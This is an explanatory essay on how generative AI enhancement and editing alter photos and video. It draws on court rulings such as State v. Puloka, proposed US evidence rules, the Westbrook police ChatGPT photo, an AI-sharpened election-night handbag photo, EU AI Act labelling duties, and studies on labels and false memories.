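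These findings show what the tools can do but don't measure how often they do it. In CP24's *AI-enhanced images fuel confusion, false accusations after Minneapolis shootings* (2026), Giancarlo Fiorella, director of research and training at the investigative group Bellingcat, said that misuse of these tools had played a significant role in spreading misinformation after the shootings. AFP found dozens of posts with "unmasked" versions of the agent who shot Good.

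People on opposite sides used the same flawed still of Pretti. Some took it as proof that he had held a gun, while Durbin used it to condemn Pretti's killing. Once the missing head became widely known, Durbin's opponents had a reason to dismiss his evidence as fake, although genuine video of the same moment existed. He could have shown the original blurred frame without losing any real detail, because the AI had invented the added clarity.

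### State of Washington v. Puloka

In 2021, Joshua Puloka shot and killed three people outside a sports bar in Des Moines, a city near Seattle. He claimed self-defence. A witness had filmed about ten seconds of the events on an iPhone and shared the video on Snapchat. According to CaseBriefsCo's *State v. Puloka*, the defence said the video would show Puloka trying to calm the situation before he had to shoot.

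The video was blurred and low-resolution, so the defence hired Brian Racherbaeumer, a videographer and filmmaker, to improve it. KING 5's *Judge blocks use of AI-enhanced video* reports that he enhanced seven videos and that the defence planned to use at least one. He processed the phone video with Topaz Video AI, a commercial program popular with filmmakers, and then Adobe Premiere Pro. Racherbaeumer testified that the Topaz software would "intelligently scale up the video" and add sharpness, definition and smoother edges.

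He had no forensic training and said he didn't know whether forensic analysts used the program, what videos its developers had trained it on, or whether it used generative AI. He agreed that its algorithms were "opaque and proprietary".

The prosecution called Grant Fredericks, a certified forensic video analyst who had testified about 300 times in ten years, roughly half of them for the defence. He said the software had multiplied the number of pixels in each frame by about 16. About 15 of every 16 pixels in the enhanced video therefore had no counterpart in the original recording. He also testified that objects had changed shape and colour, and that the software had added and removed information.

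Fredericks also objected that the enhanced version no longer allowed analysis of how the phone had stored each frame. Phones save space by storing some video frames in full and others mainly as changes from earlier or later frames. An analyst who knows which frames are which can judge whether a detail was recorded at that moment or carried over from another, which may be important in a shooting that lasts seconds.

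Washington courts apply the test from *Frye v. United States* (1923) to evidence based on new scientific methods. Whoever offers the evidence must show that the relevant scientific community generally accepts the method. The choice of community mattered in this case because filmmakers already used Topaz widely. On 29 March 2024, Judge Leroy McCullough decided that the relevant community was the forensic video analysis community. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Washington Court Rejects Novel Use of AI-Enhanced Video in Trial*, he found that forensic analysts had not peer-reviewed the software, could not reproduce its results and did not generally accept it. He also found that the defence had offered no appellate ruling or publication that approved of such video in a trial.

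McCullough also applied Washington's ordinary rules of evidence. One requires expert evidence to be reliable and helpful to the jury. Another lets a judge exclude evidence if the risk of unfair prejudice or confusion substantially outweighs its value. He wrote that the enhanced video "does not show with integrity what actually happened" and instead presented what the model "thinks" should be there. He expected admitting it to lead to a "trial within a trial" about how the software worked.

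Both sides used the original video. KING 5's *Man who killed 3 people outside Des Moines sports bar sentenced* reports that the jury convicted Puloka on 3 May 2024. On 21 June he received life in prison without parole. As of Resch's article in the January 2026 issue of *Criminal Legal News*, no appellate court had reversed the ruling on the video. Resch knew of no published US decision that approved generative enhancement as trial evidence. A trial judge's ruling doesn't bind other courts, but lawyers can cite it as an example.

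### How far the ruling's reasons go

The number of pixels is the least persuasive part of the testimony. Nearest-neighbour enlargement by the same amount also adds 15 pixels for each original one, and Fredericks named it among the methods that forensic analysts accept. The methods differ in where the new values come from. The changes in shape and colour are better evidence, because a faithful enlargement should alter neither. The published accounts of the case don't identify a change that affected the question of self-defence, such as an object in someone's hand. McCullough did not have to find one, because the defence had the burden of showing that the method was reliable and had not done so.

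Much of his reasoning concerns secrecy. Resch also cites Duke University professors Brandon Garrett and Cynthia Rudin, who argue that courts should accept only "glass box" systems, which people can examine and interpret, when someone's liberty is at stake. Openness would certainly help a lawyer find mistakes, but even if Topaz had published all its code and training videos, the software would still have had to select among patches that shrink to the same pixel. Testing it on known scenes would show a court how often it selects the wrong patch, which can't be determined from the code alone.

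*Artificial . . . evidence?*, a note by the law firm Duane Morris, suggests that another judge might decide differently if there were no usable original and an expert could explain the software better. Asking for a better explanation is reasonable. The lack of a usable original is a more worrying reason to accept enhancement, since courts would be most willing to accept it when the software had to invent the most and was least reliable.

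In this case, the rule worked against a defendant, but prosecutors have to satisfy the same test. Resch advises defence lawyers to challenge enhanced video by arguing that it isn't a "duplicate". Federal courts generally accept a duplicate in place of an original, and the rules define a duplicate as a copy that "accurately reproduces the original". A brightened video can meet that definition, but one whose pixels mostly come from a model's predictions probably can't. The prosecution would then have to justify it as expert evidence or as an illustration. Resch warns against arguing only that the jury should see the original, since the prosecution can respond by producing it.

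### The proposed federal rules

*Judicial Approaches to Acknowledged and Unacknowledged AI-Generated Evidence* (Grossman and Grimm, 2025) separates two problems that courts often discuss together. When AI evidence is acknowledged, both sides agree that AI produced it but dispute whether it is reliable. When it is unacknowledged, one side says a recording is genuine and the other says it is a deepfake, a realistic fake made with AI. The video in Puloka was acknowledged. If someone had offered the enhanced Pretti still to a court as an ordinary photograph, it would have been unacknowledged.

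The federal judiciary has drafted a rule for each problem, but neither is in force. In August 2025, it published proposed Rule 707 for public comment. The rule would cover "machine-generated" evidence that a party offers without an expert witness, if a court would treat the same conclusion from a human as expert testimony. That evidence would have to meet the same standards as expert testimony, including being based on sufficient data and reliable methods.

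Many commentators thought "machine-generated" was too broad, and some thought a new rule was premature. Others, including the American Civil Liberties Union, replied that parties were already presenting AI evidence without experts, especially in criminal cases. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) met on 7 May, decided not to advance the rule and prepared a new draft. The new draft refers to "artificial intelligence" instead of "machine-generated" evidence, requires reasonable notice to the other side, and ordinarily requires an expert to explain how the system produced the evidence. In exceptional circumstances, a judge could rely on other proof, such as convincing validation tests.

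The committee has a working draft of Rule 901(c) to cover deepfakes. A party who claims that a recording is fake would first have to present enough evidence for a reasonable person to agree. The side offering the recording would then have to show that it is more likely authentic than not. The committee is keeping this draft in reserve because courts have seen few such disputes. In a survey of federal judges, only 15 reported dealing with one.

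The committee was due to discuss both drafts with technical experts in the autumn. Govly (2026) reproduces the official notice of a meeting in Boston on 15 October, and LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration*, a submission to the committee, describes an October symposium on whether either rule is necessary. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are "inching toward mothballing" the project, amid worries about the burden on lawyers and how to define AI. In May, Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that Rule 707 was more than three years from taking effect.

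Rule 707 would not have changed the result in Puloka. It would apply only in federal courts, and only to evidence offered without an expert, but the defence had one. The rule could matter if a police officer pressed an "enhance" button and showed the jury the result. Even then, a prosecutor might argue that it doesn't apply because a picture isn't an expert opinion. Rule 901(c) covers evidence that generative AI has "fabricated, in whole or in part", but a lawyer could argue that an accidental error by honest police isn't a fabrication. Both drafts could therefore fail to cover unintended hallucinations, although judges could still apply the general rules on reliability and unfair prejudice.

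### Enhancement as an investigative lead

Enhancement is easier to defend when investigators use it to decide where to look next. Following a wrong lead does little harm if a later check will expose it. *Generative AI as Courtroom Evidence* (Feigenson and Carney, 2025) describes a lawyer with dozens of phone and surveillance videos of one incident. AI could synchronise them, make blurred pictures more legible and help the lawyer understand the events in minutes instead of weeks. Much of that work, such as lining up the soundtracks, adds no detail to the pictures.

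Video can also contain more information than any single frame. As a camera shakes, it records an object at slightly different positions on its grid of pixels, and software can combine those views to recover some real detail. This works best for things that don't change between frames, such as a parked car. In the earlier example, the difference between two frames might rule out one of the patches, so the choice would no longer depend on the prior alone.

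Reading number plates is probably the best use of AI sharpening. If two characters are unreadable and each could be any letter or digit, there are 36 × 36 = 1,296 possible plates. If the software suggests the ten most likely, police can look them up and keep only those that belong to a car of the right make and colour. They can then look for evidence independent of the enhanced picture, such as a toll record. A wrong suggestion will usually fail one of these checks.

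Faces are much riskier because the check may not be independent. If police put an invented face into a facial recognition system, it will return people who resemble that invented face. Suppose one person in 100,000 resembles it closely enough to count as a match. A search of 10 million people would then return about 100 matches, and perhaps none would be the person in the footage. An officer who compared the enhanced picture with one of these matches would see a real likeness, but it wouldn't show that the match was the person in the footage. NIST (2026), the US standards agency, warns facial examiners and other users in a reference document about the risks of applying generative AI to faces for this purpose.

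Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told KING 5 that courts should treat AI video as a visual aid, like an animation of how an accident might have happened. Jurors know that such an animation isn't real footage, but an enhanced video looks like a better copy of the original recording. A judge who allowed one as an aid would need to make the difference very clear, for example by showing both versions side by side.

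To use enhancement safely, investigators would first have to keep the untouched file and a full record of the processing. Resch's list for defence lawyers is a good starting point: the program, its version, the settings, every attempt, and the reason for choosing one result over the others. That reason matters because the same video can produce different results on different runs, and an investigator who tries 20 times and keeps the picture that looks most like the suspect learns nothing about who was there.

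Investigators can use the same variation as a test. If a tattoo appears in only three of 20 runs, the footage doesn't determine it. But a detail that appears in all 20 may still be wrong, because the model's prior could push every run towards the same mistake. Investigators could also compare the enhanced picture with a conventional enlargement. Resch lists signs of generative processing, such as waxy skin and logos that change shape between frames, but cautions that their absence doesn't prove a video is untouched.

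A laboratory should also know how often a program makes mistakes before using it on cases. SWGDE's *Fundamentals of Resizing Imagery and Considerations for Legal Proceedings* (2022) advises practitioners to validate their tools before using them. For AI enhancement, a laboratory could film known scenes, reduce the footage to typical security-camera quality, and count how often the program restores the right letter or puts the wrong object in a hand. The tests would have to cover lighting, blur and distance similar to those in real cases, and different groups of people, because a program may do worse on faces that were rare in its training data. General-purpose chatbots add another difficulty because their edits may change more than the user asked for, as in the police photograph in the next section.

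Witnesses should describe what they remember before they see an enhanced picture, because altered images can distort memories. If police use enhancement to find a suspect, they should tell the defence, even if the jury will never see the result. Resch warns in *Digital Parallel Construction* that an undisclosed AI step early in an investigation may be more dangerous than an enhanced video in court. A defence lawyer can ask the judge to exclude a video, as the prosecution did in Puloka, but can't challenge a picture that the police report never mentions.

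## A police evidence photo altered by a request for a logo

In June 2025, a police officer in Westbrook, Maine, asked ChatGPT to add the department's badge to a clear photograph of seized drugs. ChatGPT returned a new picture with altered packaging, unreadable labels and some items missing. The department posted the altered picture on Facebook and at first insisted that it was genuine.

### From the raid to the apology

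Police had raided a home on Brackett Street in late June, arrested six people and seized drugs including methamphetamine and fentanyl. An officer photographed the evidence, which included bags of white powder, a scale and a spoon. The department usually puts a real badge next to seized drugs, according to PetaPixel's *Cops Use ChatGPT to Edit Drugs Bust Photo, Goes Horribly Wrong* (2025). This time the officer used ChatGPT to add a badge to the photo, then sent it to the colleague who ran the department's Facebook page. Womack reports in *Maine PD apologizes after posting AI-edited drug bust photos on social media* that the photo was posted on Sunday evening, 29 June, but Tomic (2025) gives the day as Monday in *Westbrook Police Respond to Allegations of AI-Generated Photo*.

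Hundreds of people commented, and many pointed out malformed lettering and muddled lines. On Tuesday morning the department replied that "this is NOT an AI-generated photo", as quoted in The Daily Dot's *Maine police department caught using AI to doctor “drug bust” photo*. It assured readers that "what you see is what was seized by officers". It suggested that the packaging was foreign and that its maker might have used AI to design a knock-off.

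The explanation was wrong but not absurd, because the department's leaders knew that drug packaging often has gibberish on it. They mistook a visible defect in the picture for a feature of the packaging. They could have discovered the mistake by looking at the packages, which they still had.

The officer then showed the original photograph to Captain Steven Goldberg, and they noticed the differences. The department posted the unaltered picture with an apology at about 1 p.m. the same day. Both earlier posts were apparently down by then. In the apology, the department blamed a "photoshop app", but the police later told the broadcaster WGME that the tool was ChatGPT, according to the Miami Herald's *Police apologize after using AI-altered photo to boast about Maine drug bust*. The department also invited reporters to inspect the evidence, and the Sun Journal published a photograph of the drugs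 taken that day.

The Bangor Daily News (2025) reported that in the altered picture the words "Diablo" and "Suboxone" had become unreadable, some packages had shrunk and other items had disappeared. The Daily Dot adds that stickers and a rubber band were gone and that every other item looked different. Suboxone is a medicine for opioid addiction, so that label helped to identify what the police had seized. The garbled labels are visible defects, but nobody could have known without the original that the plain surface where the rubber band had been was a hallucination.

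Goldberg said that nobody in the department had known ChatGPT could change a picture in this way, and that the department would stop using AI for social media posts. Chief Sean Lally told the Bangor Daily News that it would also stop posting evidence photographs. The department was rewriting its social media policy, which dated from before AI tools were common, but it planned no particular training on AI. These restrictions should prevent a repeat on Facebook, but they would do less to stop an officer from using AI to tidy up a picture for a report.

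None of these accounts describes any effect on the criminal cases, and the police still had the drugs and the original photograph. The clearest harm was to the department's credibility. Karyn Sporer, a sociologist at the University of Maine, told the Bangor Daily News that the episode might add to public scepticism about the police. The denial probably made the damage worse, because the police had vouched for a false picture of evidence after the public had warned them about it.

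### How adding a badge changed the drugs

A conventional image editor adds a badge by laying a small picture over the photograph. If the photograph is 1,000 by 1,000 pixels and the badge is 100 by 100, the editor replaces 10,000 of the million pixels. The other 99% don't change, except slightly if the editor compresses the file again when saving it.

A generative editor may instead encode the whole photograph, combine it with the written request and generate a complete new picture. The model has learned to make the new picture resemble the old one, but it doesn't have to copy any particular pixel. A user who sees the same countertop, bags and scale can easily assume that the program changed only the badge. PetaPixel reports that the AI edited the entire image, which is consistent with the changes to packages far from the badge.

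As with other compressed pictures, small text tends to be the first detail lost. Nobody will notice if a model redraws a heap of powder with every grain in a different place, but a letter becomes unreadable if its shape changes much. What the model learned in training may not help much with a brand name on a drug packet, which is rarer in training pictures than a shop sign or a book cover.

In Westbrook, the bad lettering alerted the public to the problem. Image generators have since become better at text. A newer one might replace "Suboxone" with the correctly spelled name of another drug, which would give commenters much less reason to complain.

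### Keeping the rest of a picture fixed

The Westbrook photograph already contained the right value for almost every pixel in the picture the officer wanted, so a program could have avoided the error by copying those values. Someone sharpening a blurred face has no correct version to copy, because many faces fit the same blur.

The usual way to do this is with a mask, a map of which pixels may change. The program generates its edit and then combines it with the original:

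final pixel = m × generated pixel + (1 − m) × original pixel

Here m is 1 inside the area to be edited and 0 outside it. Suppose a pixel has a brightness of 100 in the original and 140 in the generated version. Outside the mask, it stays at 100, however badly the model redrew that part of the scene. Along the edge, the program can set m between 0 and 1 to hide the join. If m is 0.25, for example, the pixel becomes 110.

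This kind of region locking works only if the program copies the original pixels back at the end. Some systems treat the mask as just an extra input, so the model tends to edit only inside it but can change other areas. Others lock the compressed grid instead of the pixels. They restore the original numbers outside the mask at each step, but the decoder then turns the whole grid back into a picture, and small letters can be lost in the process. Even Yue and colleagues' improved tokenizer lost most of the smallest words this way, so locking its grid would not have reliably preserved the labels on the packages.

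Scores in the NExT-GPT paper give some evidence that masks help. DiffEdit scored far better than NExT-GPT on backgrounds. It creates a mask of the area to change by comparing the model's noise estimates for the old and new descriptions, and tries to preserve the rest. The two systems differ in other ways, so we can't attribute the whole gap to the mask.

If someone adds a lamp to a photograph of a room, its light should also fall on the walls, but a tight mask would stop the model from changing them. Developers therefore have a reason to let a model change more than the added object. Adding a flat badge to the corner of a picture doesn't require changing the rest of the image, and ordinary editing software can add one without a generator.

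Anyone with the original can also check the result by subtracting one version from the other in an image editor. If the pictures line up, everything outside the edited area should be almost black. Outlines of packages or letters there would show that the program had redrawn them. Asking the generator is less reliable, since Nano Banana Pro often gave confident assessments of pictures that didn't match the request.

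### Changes to people's faces

By autumn 2026, some tools could change a face while appearing to leave the rest of the photograph alone. BBC Wales gave five AI tools photographs of people with visible differences, such as scars, birthmarks or skin conditions, and the instruction "make this person normal". According to Tech Times UK's *'I Don't Know Who That Person Is'* (2026), ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok removed the differences in the first test but left clothing and hair unchanged. Claude and Meta AI refused. With a second photograph, Gemini refused too, while ChatGPT and Grok made the change again.

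The prompt in these tests asked for a change to the person, whereas the Westbrook edit was accidental, so the tests are better evidence of what the tools treat as "normal" than of accidental edits. Jaymie Thomas, co-founder of the group AI Wales, said that such systems are more likely to reproduce patterns that appear often in their training material. A model that redraws a face for some other reason could have the same tendency, and might remove a scar that nobody had mentioned. The BBC tests don't show how often that happens, and two photographs are too few to rank the tools.

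The case of Rhiannon Morgan, a 30-year-old from Bridgend, may be closer to the Westbrook case. Morgan has epidermolytic ichthyosis, a rare genetic condition that makes the skin grow too quickly and blister easily. In a workplace newsletter picture, her skin had been smoothed, and the redness and the hard skin on her hands had been removed. Someone had reportedly used AI only to rearrange the images. Morgan said the edit could wipe out "the hospital appointments and bullying I've been through" in seconds. The design company Canva said it does not automatically retouch photos and was looking into what happened, so the cause remains unconfirmed.

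Marie Claire's *AI Edited My Face Without Asking. At First I Laughed It Off* describes unrequested changes to the writer's face so subtle that even her partner hadn't noticed them. They moved her face slightly closer to a familiar ideal of beauty, which she found more unsettling than an obvious change would have been. IBTimes UK's *Stanford Student Says Ad Left Him Feeling 'Erased' After AI Edits* (2026) reports a more serious complaint, made in September by a student who said that AI edits to a promotional picture for the university's dining service had changed his race and gender. If somebody requested those changes, the case counts as deliberate alteration.

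This fault is harder to catch in a face than in a garbled label, because smooth skin looks normal to a stranger. Morgan recognised the error because it was her own body, but most readers of a newsletter would have no reason to doubt the picture.

### The handbag on election night

On 3 November 2026, Olivia Reingold, a staff writer at the US news outlet *The Free Press*, posted a photograph on X of a woman's feet and handbag at an election-night party in Michigan. Reingold wrote that she had seen Valentino heels, a Chanel bag, Rolex watches and other designer goods at Abdul El-Sayed's event. El-Sayed, a Democrat, won the state's Senate race. Later that night she clarified that the event was for the whole Michigan Democratic Party. The post drew 3.2 million views, according to Raw Story's *'Most loyal' Bari Weiss soldier humiliated as AI-altered El-Sayed smear goes viral* (2026).

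Viewers noticed an unnatural gloss in the picture. *Journalist Admits She Used AI to Edit Photo Smearing Democrat Voters* (Landymore, 2026) quotes *Vanity Fair*'s findings that the bag didn't match the style of others Chanel had sold and that the shoe straps had several punched holes that real Valentino straps lack. The magazine also ran the picture through SynthID, Google DeepMind's watermark detector, which indicated that someone had made or edited it with OpenAI's tools.

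On Thursday, Reingold said she had used ChatGPT to "brighten and sharpen" the picture, and she shared her originals. The A.V. Club's *Free Press journalist unashamedly admits she "sharpened" anti-El-Sayed photo with ChatGPT* gives her defence in full. She wrote that the processed picture still showed a woman wearing Valentino shoes and a Chanel bag, and that "the observation holds" because the woman was real and had been wearing those items.

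Part of this defence is sound. The originals support her claim that the woman, the shoes and the bag were real, and a bad edit doesn't prove that she misidentified the brands. ChatGPT may have added the oddities that *Vanity Fair* found, so they don't prove that the goods were counterfeit either.

The change to the bag is harder to defend. Raw Story compared the versions and found that the bag looks crinkled and uneven in the originals, with no clearly visible Chanel logo. In the posted picture, it has neat diamond quilting and a crisp clasp of interlocking Cs. The edit changed the details a reader would use to identify the brand. If the model would have drawn the clasp on either a genuine bag or a copy, readers can't use it to determine which one the woman was carrying. They have only Reingold's word for the brand, although the picture seemed to provide independent proof.

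The altered image of the bag contains both kinds of error. The program overwrote the crinkled surface visible in the originals, as it did the labels in Westbrook. It also added a logo that the originals did not clearly show, much as it added details to the Minneapolis pictures. Reingold's prompt may have named the brand, or the model may have given a gold handbag the features of a famous one.

Much of the coverage was hostile. Raw Story leans left, and Defector's *Free Press Dumbass Has An AI Whoopsie* (2026) mocks Reingold throughout. But the comparison of the bags doesn't depend on the critics' politics, because Reingold herself posted the originals. Defector also points out that any smartphone can brighten and sharpen a photograph without a chatbot. A brightness control applies a fixed calculation to the pixels, so it cannot add a clasp. A mask would not have helped here, since the whole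 picture was meant to change.

Several journalists objected mainly to the lack of disclosure. A note saying that Reingold had edited the picture with ChatGPT would have warned readers without telling them that the quilting and the clasp were new. Posting the original alongside the edited picture would have shown them both additions. In both Westbrook and Michigan, the person who made the edit had the original all along, but the public saw it only about two days later, after strangers had complained.

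## Warnings and labels: what users are told and whether it helps

Most warnings and labels, like a note saying that Reingold had edited her photograph with ChatGPT, don't tell people which details are wrong. Companies address warnings to the person using a tool, while labels are for people who see the result. Since August 2026, European law has required labels on some AI-made pictures, video and sound. Several experiments have tested how labels affect what people believe.

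### What companies ask users to check

OpenAI's terms of use from December 2024 state that output may be inaccurate and tell users to evaluate it for accuracy and suitability, with human review where appropriate, before using or sharing it. The terms cover the company's consumer services in general, so the instruction applies to images, video and spoken replies. In 2025, a shorter notice under ChatGPT's text box said that ChatGPT can make mistakes and that users should check important information.

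OpenAI's system cards are more specific and mention faults such as accidental imitation of the user's voice, but few people read these technical documents before talking to an app. Like the caution in the NExT-GPT paper, the general warnings don't explain what to check or how.

Whether an ordinary user could follow these warnings depends on the task. The officer in Westbrook could have compared the result with his original, but he had little reason to inspect the packets when he had asked only for a badge. Someone who asks for a diagram of methane can look up the molecule if they think to count the hydrogen atoms. Someone who has a 1,500-word script read aloud can follow the text while listening, but that takes about ten minutes at normal speed and removes some of the reason for using the tool.

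Other users can't check the output at all. A diner who uses ChatGPT to translate a waiter's answer doesn't understand the original, and the people who asked Grok to unmask an agent had no picture of his face to compare with the result.

The warning also reaches only the person using the tool. Durbin's staff and the strangers who attacked Steven Grove saw a finished picture, without any notice the tool may have shown the person who made it.

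### Who must mark what in the European Union

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act divides transparency obligations between providers and deployers. Providers are the companies that develop an AI system and put it on the market. Deployers are people or organisations that use one professionally, such as a newspaper or an advertising agency. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain what each has to do, but they are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the law means.

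Providers must mark generated or altered images, video, sound and text so that software can recognise them. One method is metadata, information stored in the file alongside the picture. Another is a watermark, for example a pattern of tiny brightness changes that a detector can find but a viewer can't see. A screenshot normally loses the metadata but may keep the watermark. Providers must also make a detection tool available, because people can't read a hidden mark without one.

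Deployers must disclose deepfakes with a visible or audible label that people can notice without special tools, at the latest when they first see or hear the material. The provider's hidden mark is therefore not enough. Deployers must also label some AI-written text on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. Human review doesn't exempt deepfake pictures. Artistic and satirical works need only a less intrusive disclosure.

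The European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* includes an optional icon in three versions. It also suggests spoken disclaimers for audio-only material, according to Jones Day's *European Commission Publishes Final Code of Practice on Marking and Labelling* (2026). *New EU Guidelines For AI Labelling* (Friedman, 2026) reports that the sparkle symbol many apps use for AI features is not enough to disclose the use of AI. A notice in the terms of use, which the European Commission describes as "often not read by users", is not enough either. That rule covers only disclosure of AI use, so companies can still leave their warnings about accuracy in the terms.

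The Article 50 duties began on 2 August 2026, but generators already on the market by then had until 2 December to add machine-readable marks, according to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026). Ropes & Gray's *You talkin' to me?* reports that the Council formally adopted this delay on 29 June and describes it as the only extension to Article 50.

Both duties now apply, although the deadline for older generators passed only this week. BriefTea's *EU forces AI firms to label synthetic content from today*, published on 2 December, suggests that deployers' duties also started that day, but they had applied since August. Deployers don't have to label deepfakes made before 2 August. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower limit for small companies.

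### Accidental errors and the exceptions

The law defines a deepfake as an AI-made or AI-altered picture, video or audio recording that resembles something real and that people could wrongly accept as genuine or true. The Commission interprets this objectively, so the deployer need not intend to deceive anyone. A journalist who uses AI to sharpen a photograph in good faith can therefore create a deepfake in the legal sense.

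However, the exceptions are poorly suited to accidental errors. Providers don't have to mark standard editing or changes that leave the meaning largely intact. The Commission's examples include sharpening, lightening, removing noise and reconstructing scans within medical devices. Inserting an object that changes the meaning does require a mark.

A generator can make a standard edit and add invented detail at the same time. Reingold's request to brighten and sharpen a photograph sounds like standard editing, but the generator also added the clasp. The provider can't tell from such a request whether the edit will need a mark. It would have to compare the original with the result and detect that the clasp was new. A program that could do this reliably could also have left the clasp out.

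The simplest solution is to mark every generative edit, whether or not the law requires it. Detectors found hidden marks in both the handbag picture and the enhanced still of Alex Pretti's death. In each case, someone ran the detector after people had become suspicious, so the mark confirmed that AI was used but did not stop the first viewers from being misled.

The requirement for visible labels has a larger gap, because people who use AI privately don't count as deployers. This exemption covers deepfakes that individuals share on social media in a personal capacity. Someone who only shares a picture, without having controlled the AI tool, isn't a deployer either.

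If the Pretti still had appeared in an EU country under these rules, the provider would have had to mark it, unless the edit counted as standard editing. A private user could have posted it without a visible label, and a politician's office that found it online and displayed it would have had no duty under Article 50. The Commission encourages platforms to preserve marks and labels, and a separate law, the Digital Services Act, requires the largest platforms to reduce wider risks to public debate.

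A European police department that posted its own ChatGPT edit, as Westbrook's did, would probably count as a deployer. The exception for law enforcement covers uses that the law authorises for detecting, preventing, investigating or prosecuting crime, and adding a badge for a Facebook post does not seem to be one of them. But the Westbrook officer thought he had only added the badge. Someone who believes that would probably consider the edit minor and leave off the label, so the rule works poorly when users don't know what the tool has changed.

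### What a label leaves out

The European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of certain AI systems*, a short summary of the rules, gives one aim of the rules as helping people "calibrate their trust and reliance on AI". To do that, people need some idea of how often AI pictures are wrong and in what way, but even a perfect label shows only that someone used AI.

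Suppose a website labels 1,000 AI-edited pictures, and 50 of them (5%) contain an important error. A reader who judges the pictures by the label alone will either reject 950 sound ones or accept 50 bad ones. If only 1% of the unlabelled pictures are wrong, the label identifies a riskier group, but it doesn't help the reader find the bad pictures in that group or the bad part of a picture.

*Labeling AI-Generated Content* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between telling people how an item was made and telling them that it could mislead. Article 50 of the EU AI Act combines the two awkwardly, because the risk of misleading people helps determine which pictures need a visible label, but the label only has to disclose the use of AI.

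An experiment suggests that labelling headlines as AI-generated lowers people's trust in them, even when the headlines are true or written by a person. Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated, even if true or human-made*, tested nearly 5,000 people in the United States and Britain. They varied whether a headline was true, whether AI had written it and whether it carried an AI label. Participants rated labelled headlines as less accurate and were less willing to share them. The effect was about a third as large as that of labelling a headline false.

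This was partly because people assumed AI had written the labelled headlines entirely, without human supervision. People might misread labels on pictures too. One viewer who sees "AI" on a slightly brightened photograph might dismiss a real event, while another might assume that someone had only improved the colours when the software had redrawn a face. The experiment used text, so the effect could be larger or smaller for pictures.

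Labels may also make unlabelled material seem more credible, which Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) call the implied truth effect. In one of their experiments, people who saw no warnings said they would consider sharing 29.8% of false headlines. When some of the false headlines carried warnings, people would consider sharing 16.1% of those and 36.2% of the false headlines without warnings. Readers could reasonably suppose that someone had checked the unmarked ones. The effect disappeared when the researchers also marked true headlines as verified.

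These warnings marked stories as false, which is a much stronger claim than saying that someone used AI. Still, the European rules create similar conditions, because companies must label deepfakes but private users need not. If people get used to seeing labels on AI pictures, they may be more likely to believe an unlabelled picture that a stranger has sharpened with AI on a phone.

### Edited photographs and false memories

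A label that reduces belief may not protect memory. In October 2026, *AI-Generated Content Can Plant Fake Memories, Researchers Say* (Yildirim, 2026) reported on research that Pattie Maes of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) had described to the *Washington Post*. The design matches an earlier experiment by Maes and others, *Synthetic Human Memories* (Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2024), which tested 200 people in the United States in four groups of about 50.

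Participants had two minutes to look through 24 photographs, including everyday scenes, news pictures and documentary images. After playing Pac-Man for two minutes, they saw a second set. The control group saw the same photographs again, while the other groups saw AI-edited photographs, five-second AI videos made from the originals, or AI videos made from the edited photographs.

The researchers had used Adobe Photoshop's AI to edit 12 of the 24 pictures. They added a military vehicle to one, for example, and changed a runner's ethnicity in another. Finally, people answered questions about the original photographs, such as whether they remembered the bride smiling. They could agree, disagree or say they were unsure, and they rated their confidence from 1 to 7. The table shows the average results for the 12 pictures that had edited versions.

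| Second set | False answers | Correct answers | Confidence in false answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same photographs | 18.9% | 66.2% | 4.5 |
| Videos of the same photographs | 23.7% | 58.2% | 4.4 |
| AI-edited photographs | 31.4% | 53.9% | 5.0 |
| Videos of the AI-edited photographs | 38.7% | 43.8% | 5.4 |

People who saw videos of the edited photographs gave about 4.6 false answers out of 12, compared with 2.3 in the control group. The increase for edited still photographs was also statistically significant. Only the group that saw videos of edited photographs differed significantly from the control group in confidence. The four groups did about equally well on the 12 unedited pictures, so the difference in false answers probably came from the edits and not from one group having worse memories.

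Changes to people produced the most false answers. The rate of false answers about people rose from 19.0% in the control group to 41.8% with edited photographs. The rate rose from 9.5% to 24.8% for changes to the surroundings, such as the time of day, but only from 15.6% to 20.9% for changes to objects.

The second set of pictures carried the label "AI-enhanced image", and the introduction had told participants that they would see "filtered" versions. Pataranutaporn and colleagues conclude that a passive label may not be enough. Their results show that people can form false memories despite a label. But every group saw the label, so the study cannot show whether it made false memories less common. The wording was also vague, since "enhanced" suggests better quality rather than a different runner.

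People were tested minutes after seeing the pictures, so the test doesn't show how long the false memories lasted. Some people may simply have confused the two sets of pictures, but outside a laboratory, someone who confuses a real scene with an edited picture of it can still give false testimony. The edits were deliberate, but an accidental change could have the same effect on a viewer who doesn't notice it. The paper gives the example of a phone that automatically removes a bystander from a photograph of a crime scene.

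Neither familiarity with AI filters nor distrust of the media significantly affected the number of false memories. A study of 200 people could miss a small benefit, but the result gives little support to the idea that general scepticism protects people.

Pictures could distort memories long before generative AI. Fstoppers' *How a Doctored Photo Created False Memories* (2026) describes a 2002 study in which researchers showed people a fake photograph of a balloon ride and had them imagine the event. Half of the 20 participants came to remember a ride that had never happened. The photograph accounted for less than a third of the false memories, so the imagination exercises evidently mattered a great deal. The MIT experiment needed no interviewer, but it involved changing details of a picture, not implanting a memory of a whole event.

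Neuroscience News' *Flawed AI Summaries Distort Eyewitness Memory* (2026) reports a study from Georgetown University and the University of Washington in which misleading AI summaries of a video reduced eyewitness accuracy from 84% to 45%. An investigator who gives a witness a faulty AI description of footage may therefore do as much damage as one who shows an altered frame.

### Who should have to check

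Developers who rely on warnings argue that only the user knows what an output is for. A sharpened photograph of a birthday party can show the wrong pattern on a curtain without harming anyone, but the same kind of mistake could matter a lot in a photograph of a crime. If a company had to make every picture safe for the most demanding use, it would have to withdraw tools that are useful for many ordinary purposes. Warnings allow the company to release those tools without overstating what the tools can do.

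OpenAI's tools were producing about 4 billion images a week in November, too many for any company to have people check. The user at least knows what they asked for and may have the original.

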